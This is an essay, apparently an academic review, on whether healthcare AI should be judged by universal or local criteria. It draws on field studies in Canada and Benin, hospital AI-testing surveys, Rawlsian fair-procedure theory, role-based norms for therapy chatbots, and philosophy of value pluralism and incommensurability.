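The designers included a rule giving priority to patients whose operations the hospital had already cancelled, but the system counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. One clerk recalled a man who had chartered a plane to get to the hospital and received no priority after it cancelled his operation. The system could follow the rule correctly and still fail patients like him. The clerks also knew about faults in the data. One said a surgeon always booked two and a half hours for operations that took at least three and a half.

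The study shows that the designers overlooked real harms. But Bhardwaj and Faraj did not compare outcomes, so the study doesn't show whether patients did better under the clerks, whose discretion may have had its own biases. The developers could also have corrected the cancellation rule by asking a clerk, without giving clerks any power over the design. The argument from knowledge therefore supports consulting people more strongly than it supports letting them decide.

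Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, explains why consultation may not be enough. He distinguishes outcome pluralism, where a system's outputs reflect many views, from procedural pluralism, where the people affected can also change the categories and rules behind those outputs. In one of his cases, 30 community organisations took part in a project on AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, and the researchers used majority votes to turn comparisons of images into training data. The trained model did better than the original, but many judgements remained neutral. Mushkani points out that a neutral answer may reflect balanced trade-offs or real disagreement, which a forced choice between two images would hide.

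He accepts simplification if developers limit the system's scope, explain their choices and keep a record of dissent, and if those affected can appeal or have the categories revised. In the Canadian case, that would mean letting patients challenge the definition of a cancellation as well as the date of an operation.

### Imported tools and rules in Benin

Standards written in rich countries can rest on assumptions that fail elsewhere. *Algorithmic ethics and healthcare pluralism* (Maccaro, 2026) draws on four field studies in Benin between 2016 and 2024. Nurses assessing children with malaria mostly set aside the decision trees in imported apps and relied on parents' accounts, earlier illnesses, recent travel and the season. Community health workers judged the risks of a pregnancy partly by whether the woman had transport and family support, which the prediction tools left out.

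Ultrasound technicians in Benin, who often had old or faulty machines, sent unclear images to colleagues for advice. Attempts to introduce image-classification software failed because connections were unstable and the training data did not represent local patients. A useful local criterion would be that the software keeps working when the connection drops, which a tester in a rich country might never think to include. This would make the requirements for developers stricter, whereas universalists in the dispute over HIV trials feared that local standards would loosen the requirements for researchers.

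Maccaro also treats clinicians' decision not to use a tool as an ethical judgement, a sign that they find it illegitimate as well as inconvenient. Her evidence for this is thin, because she gives no sample sizes and does not compare children whom nurses assessed with the app to those they assessed without it. The nurses may have judged better than the app, or they may have missed sick children it would have caught. Their choice shows that the app didn't suit their work, but only comparing outcomes could show whether they were right to ignore it.

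Benin had no medical device regulations of its own and relied mainly on the European Union's. Maccaro, Piaggio and colleagues (2022), in *On the universality of medical device regulations*, interviewed 18 people there, including doctors, nurses, technicians and officials. All but one said that foreign rules were inadequate for Benin. Interviewees mentioned missing spare parts, unreliable electricity and manuals in foreign languages. They still wanted protocols that followed the European rules but also dealt with local conditions.

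Copying rules can lead officials to skip local checks. *Medical device regulation and oversight in African countries*, a 2023 review, found that most guidelines in African countries followed models from richer places. It also suggests that regulators tend to trust devices with foreign certificates and see no need to examine them further.

### Five principles for evaluating healthcare AI

In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) turn arguments like these into a programme for testing medical AI. They object to judging systems mainly by exam questions and fixed datasets, and propose that evaluation should be local, task-specific, agile, reflective and community-partnered.

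Local evaluation means testing a system on a hospital's own patients, in the setting where the hospital will use it. The main example is a model from the American health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers measured its AUROC at 0.63, far below the advertised figure. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

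A task-specific evaluation must test the job the system will do. Bielick and colleagues cite a study of 2,400 real cases in which general-purpose language models could not reliably order the right tests or follow instructions for long. The study used old models, such as GPT-3.5. Bielick and colleagues think larger models probably have the same faults, but by their own principle someone would have to test the newer models on the task.

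"Agile" means that testing continues after a hospital adopts a system. In one study of 1.83 million records, the performance of four models declined over two and a half years, most noticeably at one year. In a simulation based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions, doctors who acted on a model's warnings changed what happened to patients, which made the model's later predictions less valid.

Reflective evaluators record whose priorities their measures serve, who pays them and what they assumed at the start. For example, they might ask whether a productivity gain improves radiologists' working lives or only increases revenue.

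The last principle, community partnership, is the most demanding. Communities rarely help develop medical AI, and Bielick and colleagues want their members to hold "genuine decision-making authority over evaluation criteria, success metrics, and deployment decisions", rather than only be consulted. A community board might, for instance, be able to veto model updates. In exploratory research the community can join later, but before deployment researchers must ask it whether they should go ahead at all.

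Bielick and colleagues illustrate the principles with one AI system for reading medical images in two hospitals. The table gives some of the differences.

| | Well-resourced academic centre | Community hospital with mostly uninsured patients |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Supports subspecialist radiologists | Supports general radiologists who have no immediate specialist backup |
| Whose readings to compare it with | Subspecialists on site | Community radiologists, plus any follow-up data |
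| What it should improve | Efficiency, without loss of diagnostic quality | Access, such as same-day readings and fewer unnecessary follow-up scans |
| Regular review | Monthly, by radiologists, IT and quality staff | Yearly, by a community health board |
| Formal role for the community | Advisory board of patients | Board with a veto over deployment |

Bielick and colleagues say that communities everywhere should have authority, but in the last row they give patients at the academic centre only an advisory role. They don't explain why the two groups of patients should have different powers.

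### Who can afford to test locally

The main objection to this programme is that local testing is hardest where money and expertise are scarcest. Bielick and colleagues raise it themselves, citing a survey that Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. The researchers analysed answers from 2,425 American hospitals, according to EMARKETER's *Most US hospitals aren’t testing their predictive AI models for bias*, and about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Bielick and colleagues wrongly describe all 2,425 as users. Among the hospitals that did use such models, 61% checked accuracy on their own data, as MedTech Dive reports, and only 44% checked for bias.

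Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that local checks were more common in hospitals that built their own models, had higher profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas were less likely to use predictive AI models at all.

These answers date from 2023. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the US government office for health technology policy. Most of them evaluated some of their models, but fewer evaluated all or most. The gap in use remained wide, at 86% of hospitals in health systems and 37% of independent ones, according to Healthcare Dive. *Predictive AI adoption climbs as hospitals tighten governance* notes that larger and urban hospitals were also more likely to report local checks.

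Bielick and colleagues agree that this is unjust, since the hospitals least able to test AI often treat the patients it is most likely to harm. But they blame the way health systems pay for testing, and see no reason to return to general benchmarks. They want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local testing and governments to pay for shared infrastructure. Similar hospitals could pool data on rare conditions, since one hospital alone would have too few cases. They question whether a hospital that still cannot test a system safely should use it at all. They also argue that one failed deployment costs more than carefully testing several successful ones, though they give no cost figures.

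These remedies bring back parts of a common standard. A vendor that supplies a testing tool also chooses the measures built into it. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 80% of hospitals used models from the company that supplies their electronic records, so in many places one company could provide both the model and the test. Hospitals that pool data must define a disease and a good outcome in the same way, or the combined data won't be meaningful.

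A rule that hospitals may not use AI they can't test would itself be a minimum standard for every hospital. It could also hurt the patients it is supposed to protect. A hospital without specialists may gain more from an imperfect program than a hospital with many, and it would be the first to lose the program. Bielick and colleagues go further towards a common standard by asking regulators to make all five principles compulsory.

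The remedies still leave room for local choice. A shared tool could use a hospital's own records to calculate how many cases a program would miss and how many false alarms it would raise at each decision threshold. The hospital and its community could then choose the threshold. The reply to the objection works if "local" means local evidence and local limits, but not if every community also has to invent its own measures, because poor hospitals could not afford that and nobody could pool the results.

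### Different facts and different values

People who share all their values may still need different criteria because their circumstances differ, as in the two screening programmes with different waiting lists for biopsies. Local criteria therefore need not amount to relativism, though critics sometimes suspect they do.

Much of the case for local criteria depends only on factual differences between places. A sepsis model may be less accurate for one hospital's patients than for another's. Power cuts are common in Benin and rare in Sweden. Most of the differences between the two hospitals in the table come from their staffing and their patients' insurance. Even a value monist could therefore accept different criteria for different places.

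Other claims depend on different values. Bielick and colleagues say that community members may care most about good communication and human contact, while clinicians may care more about workflow and clinical usefulness. At the Canadian hospital, a nurse manager asked whether to operate first on a patient who had waited almost a year or on one with cancer. Better predictions of the cancer's growth rate would help, but someone would still have to weigh urgency against fairness to those who had waited. Local criteria would not have removed this conflict, because it arose within a single hospital.

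Mitchell and colleagues' reasons for using different definitions of quality include both practical constraints, such as a lack of resources, and differing judgements about which combination of goods matters most.

Differing values don't imply relativism, since a value pluralist can still say it is wrong by any standard for a hospital to ignore its uninsured patients. Mussgnug allows people to reject established norms that rest on racism or sexism. Maccaro explicitly rejects both relativism and the idea that algorithmic standards can move between countries unchanged. She calls global standards essential and wants local bodies to interpret how they apply. Bielick and colleagues want every hospital to protect vulnerable groups, whatever its local customs.

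That last commitment is hard to combine with full community authority over the criteria. A community could vote to drop the checks for bias against an unpopular minority. Bielick and colleagues would presumably object, but that would mean limiting the community's authority from outside. Giving the community a veto avoids this problem as long as someone else sets a minimum standard, because a board with a veto can refuse a system that meets the standard but can't approve one that fails it.

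## The case for agreeing on a procedure or a role instead of a list of values

Supporters of universal standards and supporters of local ones both want to settle which values an AI system should serve. Other philosophers and researchers doubt that people will agree on those values. They look instead for something people could agree on, such as a fair way of making the decision or the system's role. People with very different ideas of a good life can still agree on much of what a triage nurse or a therapist ought to do.

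### Why reasonable people disagree

The American philosopher John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that sincere, well-informed people keep disagreeing about moral questions partly because the evidence is complicated, people who agree on what matters still weigh it differently, and each person judges from a different experience of life. He therefore expected the disagreement to last in any free society, and thought a government could end it only by force.

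John Rawls proposed that people look for political principles that each of them can support for their own reasons, which he called an overlapping consensus. A Catholic may support freedom of conscience because she thinks faith must be voluntary, and an atheist may support it because he thinks people should run their own lives. Such a consensus is more stable than a truce because each side would keep to it even after becoming strong enough to get its way without it.

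Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic institutions. Gabriel applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral principles. He explored three ways to find such fair principles: building on an existing consensus, perhaps about human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society (Rawls's "veil of ignorance"); and combining people's views by voting or similar methods.

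In healthcare, people are most likely to agree on general points. A patient who fears needless treatment and a radiologist who fears missing a cancer could both want a screening programme to publish its false recalls. They may still want different recall thresholds, and the programme can only use one.

### Four conditions for a fair decision

In the late 1990s the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin ran into the same difficulty when they studied how American insurers decide which treatments to pay for. People who want fair healthcare disagree about how much priority the sickest should get, and about whether a large benefit for a few outweighs a small benefit for many. Daniels and Sabin knew of no principle that everyone would accept and that was precise enough to settle such cases. They concluded that a decision can still be legitimate if the people who make it meet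 four conditions, an approach they called accountability for reasonableness.

Suppose a hospital has to choose between two AI programs for reading chest X-rays. Among 10,000 X-rays, 100 show a cancer. Program A finds 90 of these and raises 800 false alarms, while program B finds 80 and raises 300. Choosing A would mean 50 extra follow-up scans for each extra cancer found. The hospital has one scanner and a long waiting list, and its committee chooses B.

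The first condition, publicity, requires the hospital to publish its reasons as well as its choice, so it must disclose that it accepted ten more missed cancers to avoid 500 scans. The second, relevance, requires reasons that people looking for fair terms with each other would agree are relevant. The waiting list qualifies because delaying other patients' scans would harm them, but a committee member's shares in the company that sells program B do not.

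The third condition is revision and appeal. A radiologist with new evidence, or a patient whose cancer the program missed, must be able to challenge the decision, and the committee should reconsider it if the hospital buys a second scanner. The fourth is enforcement. Someone, such as a regulator, has to make sure the hospital meets the other three, for example by checking whether the committee answers appeals.

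A second hospital with the same figures and waiting list could choose program A and also meet all four conditions. Daniels and Sabin's standard is universal, but it covers only how a hospital decides, so each hospital can choose its own success criterion.

The publicity condition is harder to meet for some uses of AI than for others. *“Just” accuracy* discusses programs that help allocate scarce resources such as donor organs. If justice depends only on outcomes, accuracy matters most, but procedural fairness also requires that someone can explain the result. The paper recommends considering both the outcome and the process. The hospital in the example can explain why it bought program B even if nobody can explain how the program reads a particular X-ray, but a patient who wants to appeal against a low place on a transplant list needs an explanation of her own score.

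A hospital can meet these conditions without asking the public to vote on every purchase. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that unelected public health officials already make morally controversial decisions, which people typically have good reason to accept. Elected bodies oversee the officials indirectly, and the officials can give reasons that others may contest. The paper recommends that researchers work less on involving people in training AI and more on making AI accountable to those it affects.

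### Reasons as well as choices

A committee that wants to give relevant reasons needs to know how the public reasons, but surveys often record only what people choose. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* (Baker, Mason and colleagues, 2021) explains this problem using the example of expensive medicines that slightly extend the lives of people with terminal illnesses. In a review of 23 studies on whether the public would pay more for such gains than for other health gains, eight studies found that it would, 11 found that it would not, and four had mixed results.

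In earlier research, Baker and colleagues found that survey respondents split about evenly between two main viewpoints, while roughly 10% held a third. A majority vote would therefore have been close, and it might have favored the most common viewpoint, which ignored the budget limit that any workable policy has to consider.

Baker and colleagues distinguish three ways of dealing with disagreement. Economists tend to count preferences, ethicists look for coherent arguments, and supporters of public deliberation look for consensus. Each has a weakness when used alone. An average can hide a large minority, several incompatible views may each be coherent, and a group may agree on something that doesn't survive criticism.

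Baker and colleagues base their solution on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that people can agree on a particular decision without agreeing on the theory behind it. He called this an incompletely theorized agreement. Baker and colleagues would ask the same people about general principles, policies, and choices between groups of patients. For the principles, participants could sort statements on a grid by how strongly they agree with them, so that researchers can identify shared viewpoints. The researchers could then see at which of the three levels people agree and whether each person's answers are consistent.

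The same method could show how far an agreement about AI will hold. Two people may both want a hospital to test a sepsis model on its own patients, one because errors kill patients and the other because the model may work worse for the poor. A survey of their choices would show full agreement. But if the hospital then had to choose between a version with better average accuracy and a version with smaller gaps between groups, they would probably disagree, and only someone who knew their reasons could have predicted this.

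Baker and colleagues' framework can't determine whether a policymaker should prefer the more coherent view or the more widely shared one. They illustrate it with invented patterns of answers and accept that real data may be messier and that officials may not want such complicated evidence. Still, they make the important point that theorists turned to fair procedures because they thought people were unlikely to agree on values, but researchers had not tested whether people who disagree about principles could agree on policies.

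### Principles that people affected could accept

In *A Matter of Principle*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) apply the idea of a fair process to the principles that govern an AI system's behaviour. They criticise two common proposals, that a system should follow human intentions or that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, as incomplete when the system affects several people at once. If a hospital asks a program to fill cancelled appointments, "helpful" could mean helpful to the hospital, to the patient who can come at short notice or to the one who has waited longest.

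Gabriel and Keeling also think these answers have the wrong kind of justification. A company may have excellent reasons for its principles, but in a society where people hold different values, someone must be able to justify the system to those it affects. They conclude that AI systems should follow principles produced by a fair process, which they expect to yield a fuller set of principles that can vary with context. Umbrello (2026), in *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment*, quotes Pope Leo XIV, who similarly wrote that a more moral AI "is not enough if that morality is determined by a few".

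The full title of Gabriel and Keeling's paper describes alignment as "the fair treatment of claims", and people's claims can differ in strength. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. In the X-ray case, a patient's claim not to have her cancer missed is presumably stronger than another patient's claim to avoid an unnecessary scan, but many more patients have the weaker claim. The people running the process need some view of what makes a claim strong before they can weigh these claims.

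The veil of ignorance is one attempt to make the process fair without first agreeing on such a view. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested it in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their own position more often chose principles for AI that gave priority to the worst-off, and more often endorsed that choice on reflection. They did so because they thought more about fairness, and political orientation and attitudes to risk did not explain the pattern. The studies show that the veil changes what people choose, but we can conclude that the resulting principles are better only if we already accept that people should choose impartially.

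### What a role requires

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should follow the norms appropriate to their social role. They treat preferences as evidence of what people value, and reject the common view that an AI system should satisfy those preferences as fully as possible. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and often change them. Some people can't rank every pair of options because the values involved are incommensurable. Preferences can also be harmful or result from oppression.

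In their view, developers already do this to some extent without describing it that way. When a company asks people to compare two chatbot answers, it usually asks which one is more truthful or follows the instructions better. The raters judge how good each one is as a chatbot answer, which may differ from how much they personally like it.

The people with a stake in a system should negotiate the norms for its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is easier than combining everyone's preferences, because the parties only have to agree on general requirements, not on a ranking of all possible outcomes. They also don't have to be unselfish, as long as each benefits from the agreement.

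The table applies this account to a triage tool, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, and to a therapy chatbot.

| | Triage tool in an emergency department | Therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it serves | Everyone who is waiting | One user, perhaps for months |
| What a user may want that the role excludes | To go ahead of sicker patients | Reassurance whenever they ask for it |
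| A criterion that suits the role | Few urgent cases given a low priority | Users cope better outside the conversation |
| A misleading measure | Patients' satisfaction with their own place in the queue | Time spent with the chatbot |
| Who might negotiate the norms | Patients, nurses, doctors, ambulance crews | Users, therapists, people with experience of mental illness |

Users' preferences would be a poor guide in both cases. But agreeing on a role does not settle every question. Everyone may agree that a triage tool should put the most urgent patients first and still disagree about how many false alarms to accept. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest alternatives to a simple majority, such as giving more weight to the people errors would harm most.

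People can also disagree about what the role is. A company that calls its product a "wellness companion" may claim that it owes users less than a therapist would, even if users tell the product the same things they would tell a therapist. Mussgnug responds to this kind of claim by arguing that such chatbots belong to mental health care, but somebody still has to decide which products the argument covers.

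Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several options if negotiations fail. Developers could use norms that the parties would hypothetically agree on. Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each group can run its own. Where the effects are serious, the parties have a strong reason to agree at least on minimum safety standards. Letting each group run its own system works better for therapy than for triage, since two users can choose chatbots with different styles but patients in one emergency department have to share a queue. Relying on hypothetical agreement is risky, because whoever predicts what people would have agreed to gains much of the power that the negotiation was meant to share.

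### A written standard for therapy chatbots

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes a way to turn a role into a standard that a regulator could use. Surveys suggest that about half of chatbot users with an ongoing mental health condition turn to chatbots for help. But developers have commercial reasons to keep users engaged, and they tend to deal with the most visible dangers, such as suicide, after cases come to light. Williams and colleagues also worry that over several months a chatbot might make someone dependent on it or strengthen a distorted belief, even though no single message looks dangerous.

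Alignment plausibility is modeled on the three ways society makes human therapists safe: codes of ethics, training and supervision. An AI developer would first state the system's values, then train the system to follow them and monitor it in use. Alignment plausibility is a structured argument, backed by evidence from before and after release, that these steps together make safe and beneficial results likely. The name refers to biological plausibility, the case a medical product's maker gives for why the product should work in the body.

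Some AI companies write down their systems' values in documents they call constitutions, but Williams and colleagues find these too general for therapy. A person who is afraid of leaving home might ask a chatbot to confirm that staying in is fine. A general instruction to be helpful could lead the chatbot to agree, which might make the fear worse. A clinical constitution would include instructions not to give reassurance that encourages avoidance, and to challenge distorted beliefs gently.

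Unwritten values are hard to contest. With a written constitution, a clinician can object to a particular rule, a regulator can judge whether the rules suit the product's purpose, and a user from another culture can point out an assumption she doesn't share. Williams and colleagues want the professions and people who have experienced mental illness to help write the document. It should set a minimum standard of behaviour for the role and, beyond that, allow a range of defensible therapeutic approaches suited to the cultures it serves.

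A fictional product, TheraGPT, illustrates the argument. Its developer makes one claim each about the product's values, training and oversight, and supports each with narrower claims and evidence. If monitoring shows that users are becoming dependent, the developer has to revise the values or the training.

People who apply a written rule still have to use a lot of their own judgment. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examines two datasets in which raters compared answers, and measures how the raters implicitly ranked conflicting principles. It compares the raters to judges, but concludes that they have too much discretion and too little scrutiny. Two raters may both want to reduce a patient's anxiety and tell her the truth, but prefer different answers because they rank these aims differently. Williams and colleagues add that companies often use another AI model to judge answers,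 and that this model may have learned the same commercial bias towards engagement.

Under their proposal, developers would choose and justify their own measures, though regulators could set minimum expectations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the science of measuring alignment is far less mature than the physiology behind biological plausibility, but they believe an ambitious standard would push developers to improve it. Biological plausibility has also misled doctors. In the 1980s they gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a large trial found that some of these drugs increased deaths. A convincing account of a chatbot's values and training would likewise need to come with evidence about what happened to its users.

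A therapist sometimes has to frustrate the person she is helping, but a chatbot that does the same could become paternalistic. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance users have consented to from goals experts impose on them. A user might choose a chatbot that challenges her because she wants to overcome a fear, and accept that she won't always enjoy its answers. Laukkonen and colleagues say they can leave this choice to users without accepting relativism, and they favour many centres of oversight over a single moral authority.

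### What justifies the procedure itself

A requirement to give reasons, hear appeals or negotiate with everyone affected is itself a universal standard, and some people reject it. A hospital director may think decisions belong to doctors, and a religious believer may think scripture has already settled the question. According to Baker and colleagues, some ethicists consider public values irrelevant to good decisions because the public can be ill-informed or prejudiced. The Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020) notes that any choice of procedure brings moral assumptions with it.

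Rawls replied that political principles only have to be acceptable to reasonable people, roughly those willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do. This is a fair reply to someone who just wants his own way. But it becomes circular if people define "reasonable" to exclude anyone who rejects the procedure, and surveys about the common morality can be circular in a similar way.

A more modest defence compares the procedure with its alternatives. A patient who loses under Daniels and Sabin's conditions learns why and can try to reopen the decision. If the director or an ethicist decides alone, the patient may get neither an explanation nor an appeal. Even someone who thinks the committee is wrong about the values has some reason to prefer the procedure, especially if she can't be sure that a sole decision-maker would share her views. This argument will not persuade someone who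 is certain of winning without the procedure. It also doesn't answer the question Baum and Steingrüber raise in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) about whether those affected should decide themselves or defer to experts in ethics.

### When a fair procedure gives an unjust result

Suppose the hospital committee, to save money, passes over a better program and buys one that misses cancers twice as often in one ethnic minority as in other patients. It publishes its reasons, hears an appeal and rejects it. Kazeev and Phan's objection, that people who negotiate a standard may write their own bad values into it, applies here too.

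Defenders of procedures can say that the committee did not meet the relevance condition, since members of the minority could reasonably reject its reason. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly count an agreement as fair only if the parties started from a fair bargaining position, or if each received a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. This standard would also exclude terms that a poor hospital accepts only because it has no other supplier. But applying such a test requires people to judge whether a reason is good enough, and they may disagree about that as much as they did about the original values.

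Another answer is to limit what the procedure may decide. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* sets out guidelines based on Rawls's theory of justice, and the first is that an AI system must not threaten anyone's basic liberties. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Gabriel asks that AI systems in important public uses meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights, and promote fair outcomes, with special attention to the worst-off. With limits like these, the committee could not have chosen the discriminatory program. But people then have to agree on some values before the procedure starts.

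Rawls's earlier work helps show how much of the dispute a procedure can settle. In a fair lottery, whoever wins is entitled to the prize, because there is no right result apart from the draw. A criminal trial does have a right result, because the defendant either committed the crime or didn't, and a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The choice between finding ten more cancers and avoiding 500 scans is closer to the lottery, because either result can be acceptable if the committee reached it fairly. The program that fails a minority is more like the wrongful conviction, because the result can be wrong even if the procedure was fair.

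In *Implementing good governance strategies for human-centered AI in healthcare*, Da Silva, Denis and Régis (2024) recommend a similar division for regulation. Regulators would enforce general norms such as safety and accountability, while those who develop and introduce a system would adapt it to the interests of the people who use it. People will also disagree about where to make the division. If a program misses 5% more cancers in one group than in another, a committee may regard the difference as a disadvantage to weigh against others, while the patients in that group may regard it as an injustice that no committee has the right to approve.

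## Whether value pluralism rules out a single ranking of systems

A committee that weighs one group's missed cancers against other drawbacks assumes that it can compare them. Some people doubt this because they think there are several basic values, and they conclude that each community has to judge AI systems by its own criteria. Few of them write the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

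1. There are several basic values, and none of them reduces to another.
2. These values conflict, so one system does better by some of them and another system does better by others.
3. There is no common measure for weighing gains in one value against losses in another.
4. Therefore no single ranking of the systems is correct.
5. Therefore each community should set its own criteria.

Statements 1 and 2 are plausible, but none of the later statements follows from those before it. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh point out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* that pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability. A patient may value a short wait and a thorough examination for separate reasons, and still know that she would wait an extra ten minutes for the better examination but not an extra six months.

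A ranking may be possible even without a common measure. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes incommensurability from incomparability, which people often confuse. Two values are incommensurable if no scale with units measures both. Two options are incomparable if no positive relation, such as being better or equally good, holds between them. A judge at a music competition can rank the players without being able to say how many units separate first place from second.

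*Ethics of AI in Medicine* compares reasons for acting to forces in physics, each with a direction and a strength. If every reason had a strength on the same scale, people could in principle calculate the right choice in any situation. A pluralist can reject the idea of a shared scale and still think some reasons are plainly stronger than others.

### Conflict without a formula

Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas who made value pluralism famous, held that basic goods such as liberty and equality conflict and that no formula resolves every case. The philosopher Bernard Williams concluded from this in *Conflicts of values* (1981) that we can't conceive of a world that has eliminated every such conflict without losing something of value.

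The political theorist George Crowder objected that if value pluralism is true, people can give reasons for choosing between incommensurable values, but those reasons cannot determine the choice. Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, replied that he had failed to separate two claims. They thought it obviously true that reason does not require the same value to take priority every time, since justice should often come before loyalty but not always. But they thought it obviously false that nothing reasonable can be said in any particular case about which value should take priority.

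The distinction applies to screening. A person can see that finding one more cancer is worth two more phone calls to healthy women without believing that finding cancers always matters more than avoiding false alarms. She can also think that finding one more cancer is not worth 5,000 more biopsies. She has no general formula, but she has reasons for both judgments, and other people can discuss them with her.

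Berlin and Williams saw no reason to think a priority rule, such as "safety first", more rational than a judgement about a particular case. A committee might adopt such a rule in the hope of avoiding these judgements, but people who disagree about what matters more in particular cases are at least as likely to disagree about the rule.

Parker (2025), in *Moral craft*, gives a medical example based on his work with genetics professionals. A woman who believes that abortion is wrong has given up her job to care for a child with a developmental disorder. She learns that her second pregnancy is also affected, and after long reflection she ends it because she does not think she could care well for both children. She has some regrets but believes she chose rightly. Parker concludes that people can make reasoned decisions without a single master value that governs all the others. The example supports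 him, though another woman with the same beliefs might have continued the pregnancy for equally good reasons.

### From plural values to local authority

Even if a choice between AI systems has no single right answer, it doesn't follow that local communities should make it. The conflict between finding disease and sparing people needless treatment exists within every town, and within many patients. If neither of two systems is better, a national agency that picks one is no more mistaken than a village that picks the other.

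Berlin and Williams even thought that simple, published rules are the better way to settle some conflicts, particularly in public policy. Parker describes identical twins whose mother died young of breast cancer. Rachel wants a genetic test, but Michelle does not want to know her own risk, and Rachel's result would apply to both of them. In the health systems Parker knows, Rachel would get her test. Staff in every clinic can follow a shared expectation like this, although the conflict between the sisters remains just as real.

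Crowder rejects the argument, made by some theorists, that pluralism favours the traditions of particular communities. He grants that community is an important value, but for a pluralist it is one among several, so people should be ready to question local traditions for the sake of other values. He gives personal autonomy a special role when incommensurable goods conflict, which is a reason to consult individual patients as well as community boards.

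Berlin and Williams offer defenders of local criteria some help. They say a value may have more weight in some circumstances than in others. This makes circumstances matter, but it gives no special authority to the people who live in them.

### When neither option seems better

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Even after careful thought, neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it the better choice. Most people don't think a small rise would settle the matter, so the careers can't have been equal.

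A radiologist might have no preference between a program that finds more cancers and one that raises fewer false alarms. If one of them were then improved to raise one fewer false alarm a year, she might still have no preference.

Some philosophers think that in such cases one option is better or the two are equal, but the person choosing doesn't know enough to tell which. John Broome thinks "better" is vague in the way "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Raz thinks neither option is better and the two are not equal.

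Chang proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but their work is too different for them to be equally creative. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks that one small step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Her critics can reply that small steps add up, as they do when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain.

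A hospital can buy a program without settling this debate, but it needs to know which programs are hard to rank against each other, because two such programs may both be clearly better than a third.

### Rankings with gaps

The economist Amartya Sen worked out how much people can conclude when they cannot compare everything precisely. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he considers the story that Nero played his fiddle while Rome burned. We can say that the Romans were worse off overall if no reasonable exchange rate between Nero's delight and everyone else's suffering would let his delight outweigh their suffering. We don't need to know the exact rate.

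This reasoning produces a partial ranking, which orders some options and leaves others unranked. To build one for AI systems, people list the reasonable ways of weighing the values at stake and rank one system above another only if it does better under all of them.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz analyses parity in a similar way. He holds that one option is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if reason permits people to prefer either. On this account, a gap in the ranking may mean that more than one preference is reasonable, rather than that the people choosing have overlooked something.

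People sometimes have to choose between systems they cannot rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen holds that a choice is justified if the chosen option is not worse than any other, so a hospital may buy either of two programs that it cannot rank. Chang is stricter. She thinks a choice between truly incomparable options cannot be objectively rational, though a choice between options on a par can be.

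Sen's more permissive rule can leave a hospital with a clearly worse program than it started with, even if the hospital follows the rule at every step. The hospital might swap its program for a second that seems neither better nor worse, then swap the second for a slightly worse version of the original, because those two also seem impossible to rank. Broome answers that someone who rejects an option has also rejected anything worse than it, unless she is prepared to disown her earlier decision. A hospital can also avoid the problem by stating how it weighs false alarms against missed cases and keeping that weight fixed, which puts all the programs in one order.

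### Net benefit

Medical statisticians have a measure that makes this weight explicit. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They assumed that the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment shows how she weighs a missed case against a false alarm. The measure, called net benefit, is

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of people tested, TP the number of true positives (ill people whom the system flags), FP the number of false positives (healthy people whom it flags) and t the decision threshold.

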